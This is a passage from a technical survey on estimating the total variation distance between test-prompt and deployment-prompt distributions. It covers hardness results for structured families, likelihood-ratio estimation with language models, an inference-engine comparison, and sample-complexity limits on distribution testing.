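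Gaussians are easier, even though all their coordinates may depend on one another. A multivariate Gaussian describes a list of real numbers by a mean for each coordinate and a covariance for each pair. An evaluator might fit one to the numerical vectors that a model computes from prompts. Fu reports that Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava found a deterministic relative approximation of TV by reducing the problem to Gaussians with independent coordinates. If both covariance matrices are invertible, one linear change of coordinates removes the correlations from both P and Q. Because this change is reversible, it leaves TV the same.

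When two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, their total variation distance is TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If 768 independent coordinates each shift by a twentieth of a standard deviation, d is 1.39 and TV is about 0.51.

### A threshold in the Ising model

The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, has no arrows. Each coordinate is +1 or −1, and a graph shows which pairs interact. An input x has the weight

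w(x) = exp(Σ J_ij·x_i·x_j + Σ h_i·x_i)

where the first sum runs over the edges of the graph and the second over the coordinates. The probability of x is w(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all 2^n weights. A ferromagnetic model has positive J_ij, which favour agreement between neighbours. An antiferromagnetic model has negative ones, which favour disagreement. The field h_i pulls coordinate i towards one value, and an infinite field pins it there.

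For a Bayesian network, the probability of a complete input is easy to compute. For an Ising model, it depends on the normalizing constant Z, so even sampling can be difficult. Feng and colleagues reduced relative approximation of total variation (TV) distance to drawing approximate samples from each model and approximating its Z. Their method applies to two models on the same graph if no coordinate ever has a value that is possible but extremely unlikely given the others.

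The most striking case is an antiferromagnetic model in which every edge has the same strength J and no coordinate has more than Δ neighbours, for some constant Δ of at least 3. Let P and Q differ only in which coordinates they pin. If

exp(2J) ≥ (Δ − 2)/Δ

there is an FPRAS for TV. If exp(2J) is any smaller, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves even additive error, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with errors in only one direction, and few theorists expect it to contain all of NP. The quantity exp(2J) is the weight of an agreeing pair relative to a disagreeing one. With at most four neighbours the threshold is one half, so J = −0.34 is on the easy side and J = −0.35 is on the hard side.

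Pinning also explains why TV can't be easier to approximate than Z. Let Q be P with coordinate i pinned to +1. Then TV(P, Q) equals the probability that x_i = −1 under P, so an algorithm for TV also gives this probability. Repeating this step for each coordinate in turn, keeping the earlier ones pinned, gives the probability of a complete input, and dividing the input's weight by this probability gives Z. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a reduction of this kind to show that no FPRAS exists for arbitrary Ising models unless NP is contained in RP. When each coordinate has few neighbours and J is fixed, none of these probabilities can be very small. A small additive error is then also a small relative error, so allowing additive error doesn't make the problem easier.

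Comparing distributions on fewer coordinates can make the problem harder. In the hard-core model, two neighbouring coordinates can't both be +1, as with features that exclude each other. If the model doesn't favour +1 too strongly, Feng and colleagues' FPRAS approximates the distance between the complete distributions in time that grows like n^7. Under the same condition, it is #P-hard to approximate the distance for a single coordinate to within a relative error. That distance is the difference between two probabilities, and if they agree in their first hundred digits, an algorithm needs more than a hundred digits of each to approximate the difference this way. Approximating it to within an additive error is again easy.

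*Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems* (Li and Yang, October 2026) gives deterministic algorithms for hard-core and Ising models on graphs of bounded degree, provided that P and Q differ only in their fields. TV is the average of a function of Q(x)/P(x), and the algorithms approximate this function by a sum of waves. The average of each wave is a ratio of two values of Z, one of them with complex parameters, and deterministic methods for approximating Z can handle both. The conditions are narrower than for the randomised algorithms. In the ferromagnetic case, for example, all fields must point in the same direction and be bounded away from zero.

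Fu's method approximates the distance between two Ising models on the same tree when only the leaves are visible, for any interaction strengths. Its time bound is polynomial, but for 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1 it is on the order of 10^38 steps, too large to guarantee a practical running time.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of hidden states and emits one symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. Kiefer's *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proves that whether the distance between two such models exceeds a given threshold is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. Approximating the distance with additive error is possible but #P-hard. Approximation doesn't solve the threshold problem because the distance may be extremely close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5,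 for example, estimates accurate to three, six and nine digits may all come out as 0.5 without showing whether the distance exceeds it.

Both results still allow efficient approximation in some cases. The undecidability depends on outputs of unlimited length. Feng and colleagues note in their paper on the deterministic scheme that the #P-hardness holds when the algorithm receives ε as a binary number. A short input can then specify an error of 2^−100. For models whose outputs have bounded length, Kiefer also gave a randomised algorithm with additive error ε that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε.

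Domain reduction gives a stronger result if both models stop after exactly n symbols. Each model then unrolls into a smooth, decomposable circuit that splits off one symbol at a time, and the two circuits follow the same tree. The theorem for circuits therefore lets us approximate the distance between the models with relative error, in time polynomial in n and the number of hidden states.

### Which families could describe prompts

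The table applies when both sets of parameters are known. "Yes" means that an algorithm runs in time polynomial in the description size and 1/ε.

| Family | Exact value | Relative error | Additive error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product distributions | #P-complete | Yes, in linear time | Yes | None |
| Mixtures of products | #P-hard | Yes | Yes | Deterministic only for a fixed number of components |
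| Probabilistic circuits | #P-hard | Yes | Yes | Smooth, decomposable, same v-tree |
| Markov chains | #P-hard | Yes | Yes | Fixed length |
| Bayesian networks with fast inference | #P-hard | Yes | Yes | Same graph, for example of bounded treewidth |
| Bayesian networks in general | #P-hard | NP-hard | Yes | Hard even with two parents per coordinate |
| Gaussians | Formula if covariances are equal | Yes | Yes | None |
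| Antiferromagnetic Ising, up to the threshold | #P-hard in general | Yes | Yes | Same graph, few neighbours, no tiny conditional probabilities |
| Antiferromagnetic Ising, past the threshold | Hard | No, unless NP = RP | No, unless NP = RP | Worst case over graphs and pinned coordinates |
| Hidden Markov models | Comparison with a threshold undecidable | At least as hard as additive | #P-hard | Unlimited length, ε in binary |

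An evaluator doesn't need these algorithms to compare topic counts, because the half-sum is easy to compute directly from a list of fifty topic shares. The algorithms could be useful for metadata. Twenty fields with five values each, such as language, region, length band and type of attachment, have about 10^14 combinations, far too many to estimate one by one from logs. A mixture with one component per topic, or a tree-shaped Bayesian network, might describe the joint distribution of these fields reasonably well with a few hundred or a few thousand parameters. As with any summary, the resulting TV is a lower bound on the distance between the distributions of full prompts.

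Someone still has to estimate those parameters, at least for the deployment distribution, and the estimation errors will usually be much larger than ε. If each fitted model is within 0.01 of the true distribution, a computed distance of 0.000001 shows only that the true distance is at most about 0.02. A relative-error guarantee is mainly useful when people have designed both distributions, for example when comparing two versions of a script that generates prompts.

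Raw text doesn't fit any of these families. The next word can depend on a name, an open bracket or an instruction from hundreds of words earlier, and a Markov chain of tokens doesn't capture such dependencies. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe, every distribution is a mixture of product distributions if the number of components may be as large as N. For prompts of 100 tokens, that would mean about 10^518 components. Language models describe text far better, but they compute each token's probability from all the tokens before it, without the structure these algorithms rely on. An evaluator can still use such a model to compute the probability of a given prompt.

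## Estimation when probabilities can be queried, as with language models

If an evaluator can draw inputs from one distribution and look up each input's probability under both, it is easy to estimate the TV distance to within an additive error. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how long the inputs are.

The method, known as the likelihood-ratio estimator, is the plain sampling described for structured families. It draws x from P and averages the score max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)). In the four-type example, an exam question scores 1 − 0.10/0.45 = 0.78, a coding request scores 0.17, and the other two types score 0. Since 45 per cent of test prompts are exam questions and 30 per cent coding requests, the average is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40.

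Every score lies between 0 and 1, which is all that Hoeffding's inequality requires. For the mean of m independent scores,

probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

Setting both the right-hand side and ε to 0.05 gives m = ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 draws. That is enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whether there are four possible inputs or 10^518. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many draws, about 18,400.

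Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, called this combination of samples and probabilities dual access. Their example was Google's published model of five-word sequences, which came with the texts behind it. They proved that every algorithm with dual access needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, so the simple average is optimal up to a constant. With samples alone, the number of draws must grow almost in proportion to N. The method still works if each probability is correct to within a factor of about 1 ± ε/4.

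None of this contradicts the hardness of Statistical Difference, where many runs of a program may produce the same output. A language model produces each sequence of tokens by exactly one series of choices, so its probability is easy to compute.

### What the lookups cost

Price and colleagues worked out how many queries this takes for two language models that write texts of n tokens. Each query submits the beginning of a text and returns, depending on the access, the full list of next-token probabilities, a noisy version of that list, or a single sampled token. In the table, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next, and σ is roughly the relative error of a noisy probability. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the value of the middle column's formula for n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.019, a noise level that Price and colleagues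 measured on real software.

| Reply to a query | Enough queries | Queries that any method needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 236,000 |
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 2 billion |

With exact probabilities, drawing a text of n tokens takes n queries and scoring it under both models takes another 2n, so 740 texts of 500 tokens require about 1.1 million queries.

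The matching lower bound comes from pairs of models that differ only in how they choose the last token of a long string. Every token is 0 or 1. The first few tokens pick one of many blocks, each equally likely under both models. Each block has its own secret string, which both models then follow until the last token. In a "matching" block, both models choose the last token by a fair coin flip. In a "split" block, one model always ends with 0 and the other always ends with 1. The TV between the models is therefore the proportion of split blocks.

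An algorithm has to reach the end of a block's secret string to find out whether the block is split. Each query reveals only about one more token, so this takes about n queries. Estimating a proportion to within ε requires sampling about 1/ε² blocks, so the total is about n/ε² queries.

Real systems often return slightly different probabilities for the same query, depending on which other requests the hardware is handling. This noise accumulates along the text and inflates the estimated distance, so even a model compared with itself appears to be at a positive distance. Averaging r repetitions of every query reduces the accumulated variance to about nσ²/r. Reducing the resulting error to ε takes about nσ²/ε² repetitions of each query, or about n²σ²/ε⁴ queries in total for n positions in each of 1/ε² texts.

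Price and colleagues avoid the extra factor of 1/ε² with a multilevel estimator. It first scores many texts with few repetitions, which gives a stable but biased average. It then estimates how much the average would change each time the number of repetitions doubled, and adds these corrections. Each correction compares two scores of the same text, which become more alike as the repetitions increase, so later corrections need fewer texts. Each doubling roughly doubles the queries per text and halves the number of texts, so every level uses about the same number of queries, and only about log(1/ε) levels are needed. In tests on real software the gain was modest, with the multilevel estimator needing up to 1.3 times fewer queries than an estimator using the best fixed number of repetitions, chosen with hindsight.

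A single sampled token counts as a very noisy list that puts all the probability on one token, so its σ² is just below K. This is why n²K appears in the last row of the table.

### Two engines with the same weights

Price and colleagues used the estimator to compare vLLM and SGLang, two inference engines (programs that run a language model and serve its output). Both engines ran Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights and kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Each generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. The estimated TV was 0.586. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling error with 1,024 independent texts is below about 0.04 with 95 per cent confidence.

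About half of the estimate, 0.29, came from texts containing a token that one engine's truncation excluded. If two tokens are almost tied for twentieth place, a rounding difference can put one on vLLM's list and the other on SGLang's. When vLLM picks its twentieth token, the whole text has probability zero under SGLang. Such a text gets the maximum score of 1, so it adds only its own probability to TV, but it makes KL infinite however rare it is.

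The estimate depends heavily on the settings. It rose to 0.86 when the engines kept only 5 tokens at each step and fell to 0.45 when they kept 100. The part due to excluded tokens shrank from 0.73 to 0.06 between these settings. A coding request gave 0.37 instead of 0.586. The distance also grew with the length of the text, as small differences added up.

Both engines offer a function that computes the probability of a finished text in one call, but its arithmetic differs from that used to generate text. SGLang's function assigned probability zero to 37 per cent of the texts that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues therefore replayed every text through the engines token by token. A simple estimator that used only sampled tokens fell far short of 0.586 even after 250,000 resamples per text, because a typical text contains at least one token with a probability below 0.001.

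A TV of 0.586 would allow the engines' failure rates to differ by up to 59 percentage points. A gap that large seems very unlikely for identical weights, and much of the distance probably reflects which of several acceptable words the story uses. So TV between long texts can be measured, but it includes many differences that don't matter to an evaluator.

### Fitting a model to each collection of prompts

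The method applies directly to prompts when language models generated both collections. For example, before release, a developer could compare the model that generates test prompts with a model that simulates users. Generating 740 prompts would be enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05.

The evaluator needs the overall probability of each prompt. If a script first inserts one of 50 topics into the generator's instructions, this probability is an average over the 50 versions of the instructions, which is easy to compute. If the generator reasons at length before writing the prompt, the average is over every possible piece of reasoning, so the evaluator can only estimate it.

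Real traffic has no such generator. The obvious substitute is to fit one language model to the test prompts and another to the logs, then estimate the distance between the two models. Call the fitted models P̂ and Q̂. The triangle inequality gives

|TV(P̂, Q̂) − TV(P, Q)| ≤ TV(P, P̂) + TV(Q, Q̂)

The result can therefore be wrong by as much as the sum of the two fitting errors. If the fitted models are 0.40 apart and the fitting errors are 0.10 and 0.20, the true distance could be from 0.10 to 0.70.

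Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) discuss this approach for comparing machine-written text with human text in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*. They note that a language model fitted only to a standard evaluation set will be poor, because such a set has one to ten thousand sentences and the best language models train on millions or billions. A model fitted only to a suite of 4,000 prompts will be poor for the same reason.

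They also suggest fitting both models by the same method so that the biases balance out. This may help, but the estimate can still err in either direction. The estimated distance will be too small if both models stay close to the pretrained model they started from, and close to 1 if each memorises its own collection.

### Why nobody can check the fit

An evaluator could allow for the fitting errors if they were measurable. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, the average of −ln Q̂(x) over real prompts that the model hasn't seen. It has two parts:

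cross-entropy = entropy of Q + KL(Q‖Q̂)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the prompts are, and it would remain even with a perfect model. The KL term is the fitting error, and by Pinsker's inequality a small KL would imply that TV(Q, Q̂) is small. But the evaluator can measure only the sum of the entropy and the KL term.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write like users. They report a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy per token) on user messages from held-out conversations of 8.30 for a model with one billion parameters and 5.60 for one with eight billion. The entropy of the messages is the same for both models, so the larger model's KL divergence is lower by the full difference in cross-entropy, about 0.39 nats per token.

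The model's perplexity of 5.60 doesn't determine how well it fits real prompts. Its cross-entropy is ln 5.60, or about 1.72 nats per token, so a 100-token prompt has a cross-entropy of about 172 nats, and the KL could be anything from 0 to 172. To prove a TV of at most 0.1 with Pinsker's inequality, the evaluator would have to show that the KL for the whole prompt is at most 0.02, which requires knowing the entropy of real prompts to within 0.0002 nats per token. On PRISM, a different collection of conversations, the same model's perplexity was 14.92. The model may fit those users worse, or their messages may be harder to predict, and perplexity alone can't show which.

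Estimates of the entropy of English are much less precise than that. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a cross-entropy of 2.56 per token for one corpus, which is only an upper bound on the entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the cross-entropy of web text falls as four language models see more context. It was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, so the true entropy could be much lower than any measured value. With fewer than 100 characters of context, as in a short prompt, the models' results differed considerably.

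Another possible check is to compare a model's cross-entropy on real text with the entropy of its own predictions. The two would agree if the model were perfect, and Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement for three of their four models at long contexts. They point out, however, that agreement doesn't prove a perfect fit, since a model that ignores context and just reproduces the overall frequency of each word would also pass this test.

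Fitting two models to the same logs can at least expose a bad fit. If the models are 0.60 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.30 or more from Q. Such fits do differ in practice. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared small models whose training differed only in the random seed, and estimated the KL between them at about 0.1 bits per byte, or about 97 bits per text at the average length of 972 bytes. A KL that large doesn't prove that TV is large, but Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful upper bound on TV.

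Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds can become less alike during training even while each one's cross-entropy improves. On infrequent tokens, the models ended training further apart than they started, which is a bad sign for an evaluator interested in rare requests. Even if two fitted models agree, they might share the same mistake.

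Even if the models fit badly, they define a discriminator that guesses "test" when P̂(x) > Q̂(x) and "deployment" otherwise. Its accuracy on fresh prompts gives a lower bound on TV(P, Q), as any discriminator's does, but the guarantee on failure rates requires an upper bound.

### Families for which learning first works

Fitting first and comparing afterwards does come with a guarantee for some structured families. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that P and Q belong to known families and the algorithm has samples from both. A learning theorem for the family gives the number of samples needed to bring the fitted distribution within β of the true one with high probability, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure the fitting error.

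The comparison step draws further inputs from P and applies the likelihood-ratio estimator with the fitted probabilities. If the algorithm can compute these probabilities only to within a factor 1 ± γ, the total error is at most

3β + 2γ/(1 − γ) + ε

Two of the three β's come from the triangle inequality. The third arises because the samples are drawn from P rather than its fitted version. The γ term covers errors in the probability ratio, and ε is the sampling error of the average. When β, γ and ε are all 0.01, the total is about 0.06.

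The next table gives the number of samples for a total error of ε, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For Bayesian networks, v is the number of values per coordinate and d is the largest number of parents.

| Family | Samples | Example with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Product distributions | n/ε² | 20 yes-or-no features: 8,000 |
| Bayesian networks with known graphs | v^(d+1)·n/ε² | 20 five-valued fields, one parent each: 200,000 |
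| Gaussians | n²/ε² | 768 coordinates: 236 million |
| Ferromagnetic Ising models | n⁸/ε⁴ | 20 coordinates: about 4 × 10^15 |

For Bayesian networks, P and Q may have different graphs, and inference doesn't have to be fast, because the error is only additive. For Ising models, the learning step works whether or not the model is ferromagnetic, but the full result is restricted to ferromagnetic models because it needs the normalizing constant Z, which can be approximated efficiently in that case. The Ising bound grows exponentially with interaction strength, so for now it is mainly of theoretical interest.

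All of these guarantees assume that the data come from the family, which may be roughly true of a few metadata fields but isn't true of text. Sample size is a problem even for metadata. With a suite of 4,000 prompts, again ignoring constants, the error is about 0.07 for 20 independent yes-or-no features and about 0.35 for 20 five-valued fields with one parent each, which is more than a third of the range of TV.

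## What samples alone can and cannot show

Fitting one model to the test prompts and another to the log leaves an error that nobody can measure. Comparing the two collections directly, without assuming anything about P and Q, might work better.

The number of samples needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In identity testing, the evaluator knows P exactly and uses samples from Q to decide whether Q equals P or is at least ε away in TV distance. In closeness testing, the evaluator knows neither distribution and makes the same decision using samples from both. In distance estimation, the evaluator estimates TV(P, Q) to within ε.

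### Why repeats matter

Renaming the inputs in the same way in both distributions doesn't change the TV distance between them. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, used this fact to show that a closeness tester doesn't need to know what the inputs are. It needs only the fingerprint of the samples, which lists, for each i and j, how many inputs occurred i times in one sample and j times in the other. If no input occurs more than once across the two samples, the fingerprint gives only the sample sizes.

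The birthday paradox therefore limits identity testing. Two draws from a uniform distribution over N inputs coincide with probability 1/N. If Q is at distance ε from uniform, that probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N, so a tester can count matching pairs and check whether there are more than a uniform distribution would produce. But m draws form only about m²/2 pairs, so matches start to appear only when m is around √N. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) gives this as the reason no test can succeed with far fewer samples. With ε included, the test needs on the order of √N/ε² samples, and that many are enough for any known P.

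Closeness testing needs more samples than identity testing because matches among common inputs make differences among rare inputs hard to detect. Batu and colleagues describe a hard pair of distributions, here with N equal to one million. Each distribution puts half of its probability evenly on the same 10,000 common inputs and the other half evenly on 250,000 rare inputs of its own, so TV is 0.5. With 1,000 samples from each, the common inputs produce about 25 matches between the two samples. If the distributions were identical, the rare inputs would add about one more match, which is too few to notice because the count fluctuates by about 5. With 10,000 samples from each, the rare inputs would add 100 matches against fluctuations of about 70, so the difference begins to show. In general this happens at around N^(2/3) samples from each, and Valiant proved that no other test can succeed with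 far fewer. An evaluator who knew P could set the common inputs aside, which is why √N samples are enough for identity testing.

The two samples needn't be the same size. In *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015) showed how much a larger sample from one distribution can make up for a smaller one from the other. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, closeness testing with 4,000 prompts from each side works for N up to about 250,000. Replacing one side with a log of a million prompts raises the limit to about 4 million. A longer log could raise it to about 16 million but no further, because the smaller sample must contain about √N prompts.

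Valiant and Valiant showed that estimating the distance to constant error takes on the order of N/log N samples. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (2014) compares this with the order of N samples needed to learn a whole distribution. An evaluator who wants only the distance therefore saves at most a logarithmic factor.

The table applies these formulas, without constants, to four kinds of input. For prompts, N is a rough estimate. Naous and colleagues' larger user model has a perplexity of 5.6, and treating that as the number of likely choices per token gives about 9 × 10^14 prompts of 20 tokens.

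| Inputs | N | Identity, √N | Closeness, N^(2/3) | Estimation, N/ln N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 topics | 500 | 22 | 63 | 80 |
| 20 yes-or-no features | 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| Prompts of 20 tokens | 9 × 10^14 | 30 million | 9 billion | 3 × 10^13 |
| Prompts of 100 tokens | 7 × 10^74 | 3 × 10^37 | 8 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^72 |

A product that receives ten million prompts a day, all 20 tokens long, would collect enough prompts for identity testing in three days and for closeness testing in under three years. Collecting enough to estimate the distance would take more than 7,000 years.

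### What tolerance costs

Identity and closeness tests are also less useful because an evaluator already knows that P and Q differ. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, repeat the statistician Jerome Friedman's warning that a good enough classifier with enough data will reject equality however small the difference is. Tolerant testing is more useful because it decides whether the distance is at most a or at least b, for some a below b.

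Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, found the cost for every a and b. If P is known, the number of samples that suffices is of order

√N/b² + N × max(a/b², (a/b²)²)

No method can use fewer samples than the same formula gives with N/log N in place of the second N. If both distributions are unknown, the first term becomes the larger of √N/b² and N^(2/3)/b^(4/3), and the second term stays the same. The next table shows the formula with N and with N/log N for a known P, a million possible inputs and b = 0.5, again without constants.

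| Accept if TV is at most | Samples needed by any method | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,300 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 7,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.25 | 76,000 | 1 million |

Allowing a tolerance of about 1/√N, here 0.001, requires almost no extra samples. For prompts of 100 tokens, 1/√N is below 10^−37, which is too small a tolerance to be useful. The number of samples needed to tell a distance of a from a distance of b depends on a/b² rather than a/b. Telling 0.05 from 0.1 therefore takes about 25 times as many samples as telling 0.25 from 0.5, although b is twice a in both cases.

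Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* that, for any property that doesn't depend on the names of the inputs, tolerance at most squares the number of samples needed, apart from logarithmic factors. The increase from √N to N/log N nearly reaches that limit.

### Two worlds that look the same

Samples of free text can't establish that TV is small. We can see why by comparing two hypothetical worlds with the same N possible prompts. In one, testers and users both draw uniformly from all N prompts, so TV is 0. In the other, someone has secretly split the prompts into two random halves. Testers draw uniformly from one half and users from the other, so TV is 1.

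If no prompt occurs twice, the samples contain no information about which world produced them, because every list of distinct prompts is equally likely in both. This holds in the second world because the split is random and the evaluator doesn't know it. With M samples in total, the chance of any repeat is at most about M²/N in either world. For 4,000 test prompts and a log of one million, this bound is about 0.1 per cent if prompts are 20 tokens long and about 10^−63 if they are 100 tokens long.

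Suppose an evaluator computes an upper confidence bound U that is at least TV with probability at least 95 per cent, for every possible P and Q. In the world with split prompts, TV is 1, so U must be 1 at least 95 per cent of the time. The samples look the same in the other world except with probability 0.1 per cent, so U is also 1 there at least 94.9 per cent of the time, although the true distance is 0. A distribution-free upper bound for such prompts is therefore almost always the trivial bound of 1. More computing power wouldn't help, whereas with pseudorandom distributions an unlimited computer could find the difference.

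Knowing P exactly doesn't help much either. Suppose P is uniform over 10^75 prompts, and users draw uniformly either from all of them or from a secret random list of 10^14. In both cases, a log of one million prompts will almost certainly contain no repeats, so it gives almost no evidence of which case holds. Yet the TV distance from P is 0 in the first case and practically 1 in the second.

A similar result holds for continuous data, such as the numerical vectors that a model computes from prompts. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) cites a theorem about the error rate of the best possible classifier, which equals (1 − TV)/2. For every sample size and every estimator of this rate, some pair of distributions makes the estimator's average error come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or exceed it, which corresponds to an error of 0.5 in TV. Always guessing a TV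 of 0.5 without using the data is never off by more than 0.5, so no estimator has a better worst-case guarantee than this guess.

Statisticians have known of such limits since 1956, when Bahadur and Savage showed that no useful confidence interval exists for the mean of an arbitrary distribution. A huge value too rare to appear in the sample can shift the mean by any amount. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) traces the later results and derives its own with the same kind of argument, which compares two cases that samples can't distinguish.

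### Five hundred topics

The argument depends on N being much larger than M², so it fails for a short list of categories. Suppose the evaluator sorts 4,000 test prompts and a million logged ones into 500 topics. The obvious estimate of the distance between the two topic distributions is the TV between the observed topic shares. In a sample of m prompts, the distance between the observed and true shares is at most ½√(N/m) on average, and with probability 97.5 per cent it exceeds that bound by at most √(ln 40/(2m)). The two terms add up to about 0.20 for the test prompts and 0.013 for the log. By the triangle inequality, the true distance between the topic distributions is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most the observed distance plus 0.21.

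That upper bound is valid whatever the topic shares are, but it isn't tight. Nearly all of the margin comes from the small test suite. With 100,000 test prompts, perhaps generated by a script, the margin would shrink to about 0.05. The estimate also tends to be too high. If testers and users had identical, perfectly even topic shares, the observed distance would still be about 0.14, because a suite of 4,000 prompts has only about eight per topic and these counts vary by chance.

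Jiao and colleagues constructed an estimator that, in the worst case, is about as accurate with m samples as the obvious estimate is with m ln m. With 4,000 prompts, it does about as well as the obvious estimate would with 33,000. Ignoring constants, the typical error due to the suite falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The estimator still measures only the distance between topics, not between full prompts.

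### Lower bounds are possible

An evaluator can show that TV is large with few samples by finding one event whose probability differs greatly between the two distributions. If the evaluator fixes an event S in advance, the share of m fresh prompts that fall in S is usually within about 1/√m of its true probability, however large N is. A trained discriminator provides such an event, namely the set of prompts it assigns to deployment. If it correctly classifies 200 held-out prompts from each distribution, TV is at least 0.96 with 95 per cent confidence.

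Michel and Näf call a figure of this kind a high-probability lower bound, meaning that it exceeds the true TV with at most a chosen probability. They point out that zero always qualifies, so a valid bound can still be uninformative. In one of their examples, two distributions differ only in that one per cent of the second comes from a shifted cluster, so the true TV is just under 0.01. They gave a classifier 10,000 points from each. With the usual cut-off of one half, its results showed no significant difference. With a stricter cut-off, it flagged 75 points from the second distribution and 13 from the first, which is strong evidence of a difference.

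The discriminator's bound is lower than the true TV by exactly twice the discriminator's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible discriminator. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) therefore treats the bound as an estimate of TV when the discriminator is close to optimal. But verifying that it is close to optimal requires knowing the lowest possible error rate, which determines TV.

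In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) found the same asymmetry in other quantities. A statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but can't in general say that it has at most three, because other peaks may be too small to detect in the sample.

The asymmetry remains even when the auditor has an expert helper. In their work on verification, Canonne and colleagues consider an auditor with a few samples and an untrusted helper who knows the whole distribution, such as a developer with the complete log. The auditor needs only a constant number of samples, whatever N is, to confirm that the distribution is far from uniform, but needs on the order of √N to confirm that it is uniform, as Chiesa and Gur had shown. An auditor can work out alone everything an honest helper would say about a uniform distribution, so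 if a helper made it possible to confirm uniformity with fewer samples, the same method would work without the helper. The birthday paradox rules that out.

### The limit for KL

Samples alone cannot reliably establish even a large lower bound on KL. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves this for an evaluator who knows P completely and has m samples from Q. If the evaluator's procedure gives a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ that bound is at most ln m. For a log of one million prompts, ln m is about 13.8. With δ = 0.01, the bound has at least a 96 per cent chance of being no larger than this, even if the true KL is infinite.

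The proof again compares two cases, Q and a mixture Q′ that draws from P with probability 1/m and from Q otherwise. Every input is at least 1/m times as likely under Q′ as under P, so P(x)/Q′(x) is at most m and KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln m. But with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, which is at least 1/4, m samples from Q′ include none from P and are distributed exactly like m samples from Q. So if a procedure reported more than ln m on samples from Q with probability above 4δ, it would also report more than ln m on samples from Q′ with probability above δ, and that report would be wrong.

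Certifying a KL of 100 would thus take at least e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) logged prompts. Distances of that size are plausible for long texts, because KL adds up over tokens. Upper bounds on KL are no easier, because a single rare prompt missing from Q can make KL infinite without visibly changing the log.

As a practical alternative for estimating mutual information, a special case of KL divergence, McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting models and taking the difference between their cross-entropies. This can give large and realistic values, but they acknowledge that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

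### Real text is not the worst case

Coin-flip splits occur in machine learning. A developer who randomly assigns each prompt in a collection of distinct prompts to a training set or a test set creates two disjoint halves with a TV of 1. An outsider can't tell them apart, but a model that has memorised its training prompts may still do better on those. It is still reasonable to object, as with pseudorandom distributions, that real prompts are nothing like this, because nobody assigns them to testers and users by flipping a coin.

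The impossibility also holds when prompts aren't equally likely. If P and Q both equal the same realistic distribution of prompts, we can draw two secret lists from it, each with 10^14 entries, and have testers pick at random from one and users from the other. The samples look exactly as before unless someone picks the same entry twice, which has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening with a log of one million. Common prompts such as "hello" appear about equally often in both lists and add almost nothing to the distance, while almost all prompts much rarer than one in 10^14 appear in only one list. The TV between the lists is therefore about the share of traffic that consists of such rare prompts, and a distribution-free upper bound can't be much below that share. If stock phrases made up a tenth of the traffic and the rest were long and unique, the bound would have to be about 0.9, even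 for identical distributions.

To get a useful upper bound, the evaluator must make an assumption that rules out these lists. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* reaches the same conclusion about estimating an unknown curve, which requires an assumption such as smoothness. Samples can confirm some of the possible assumptions but not others.

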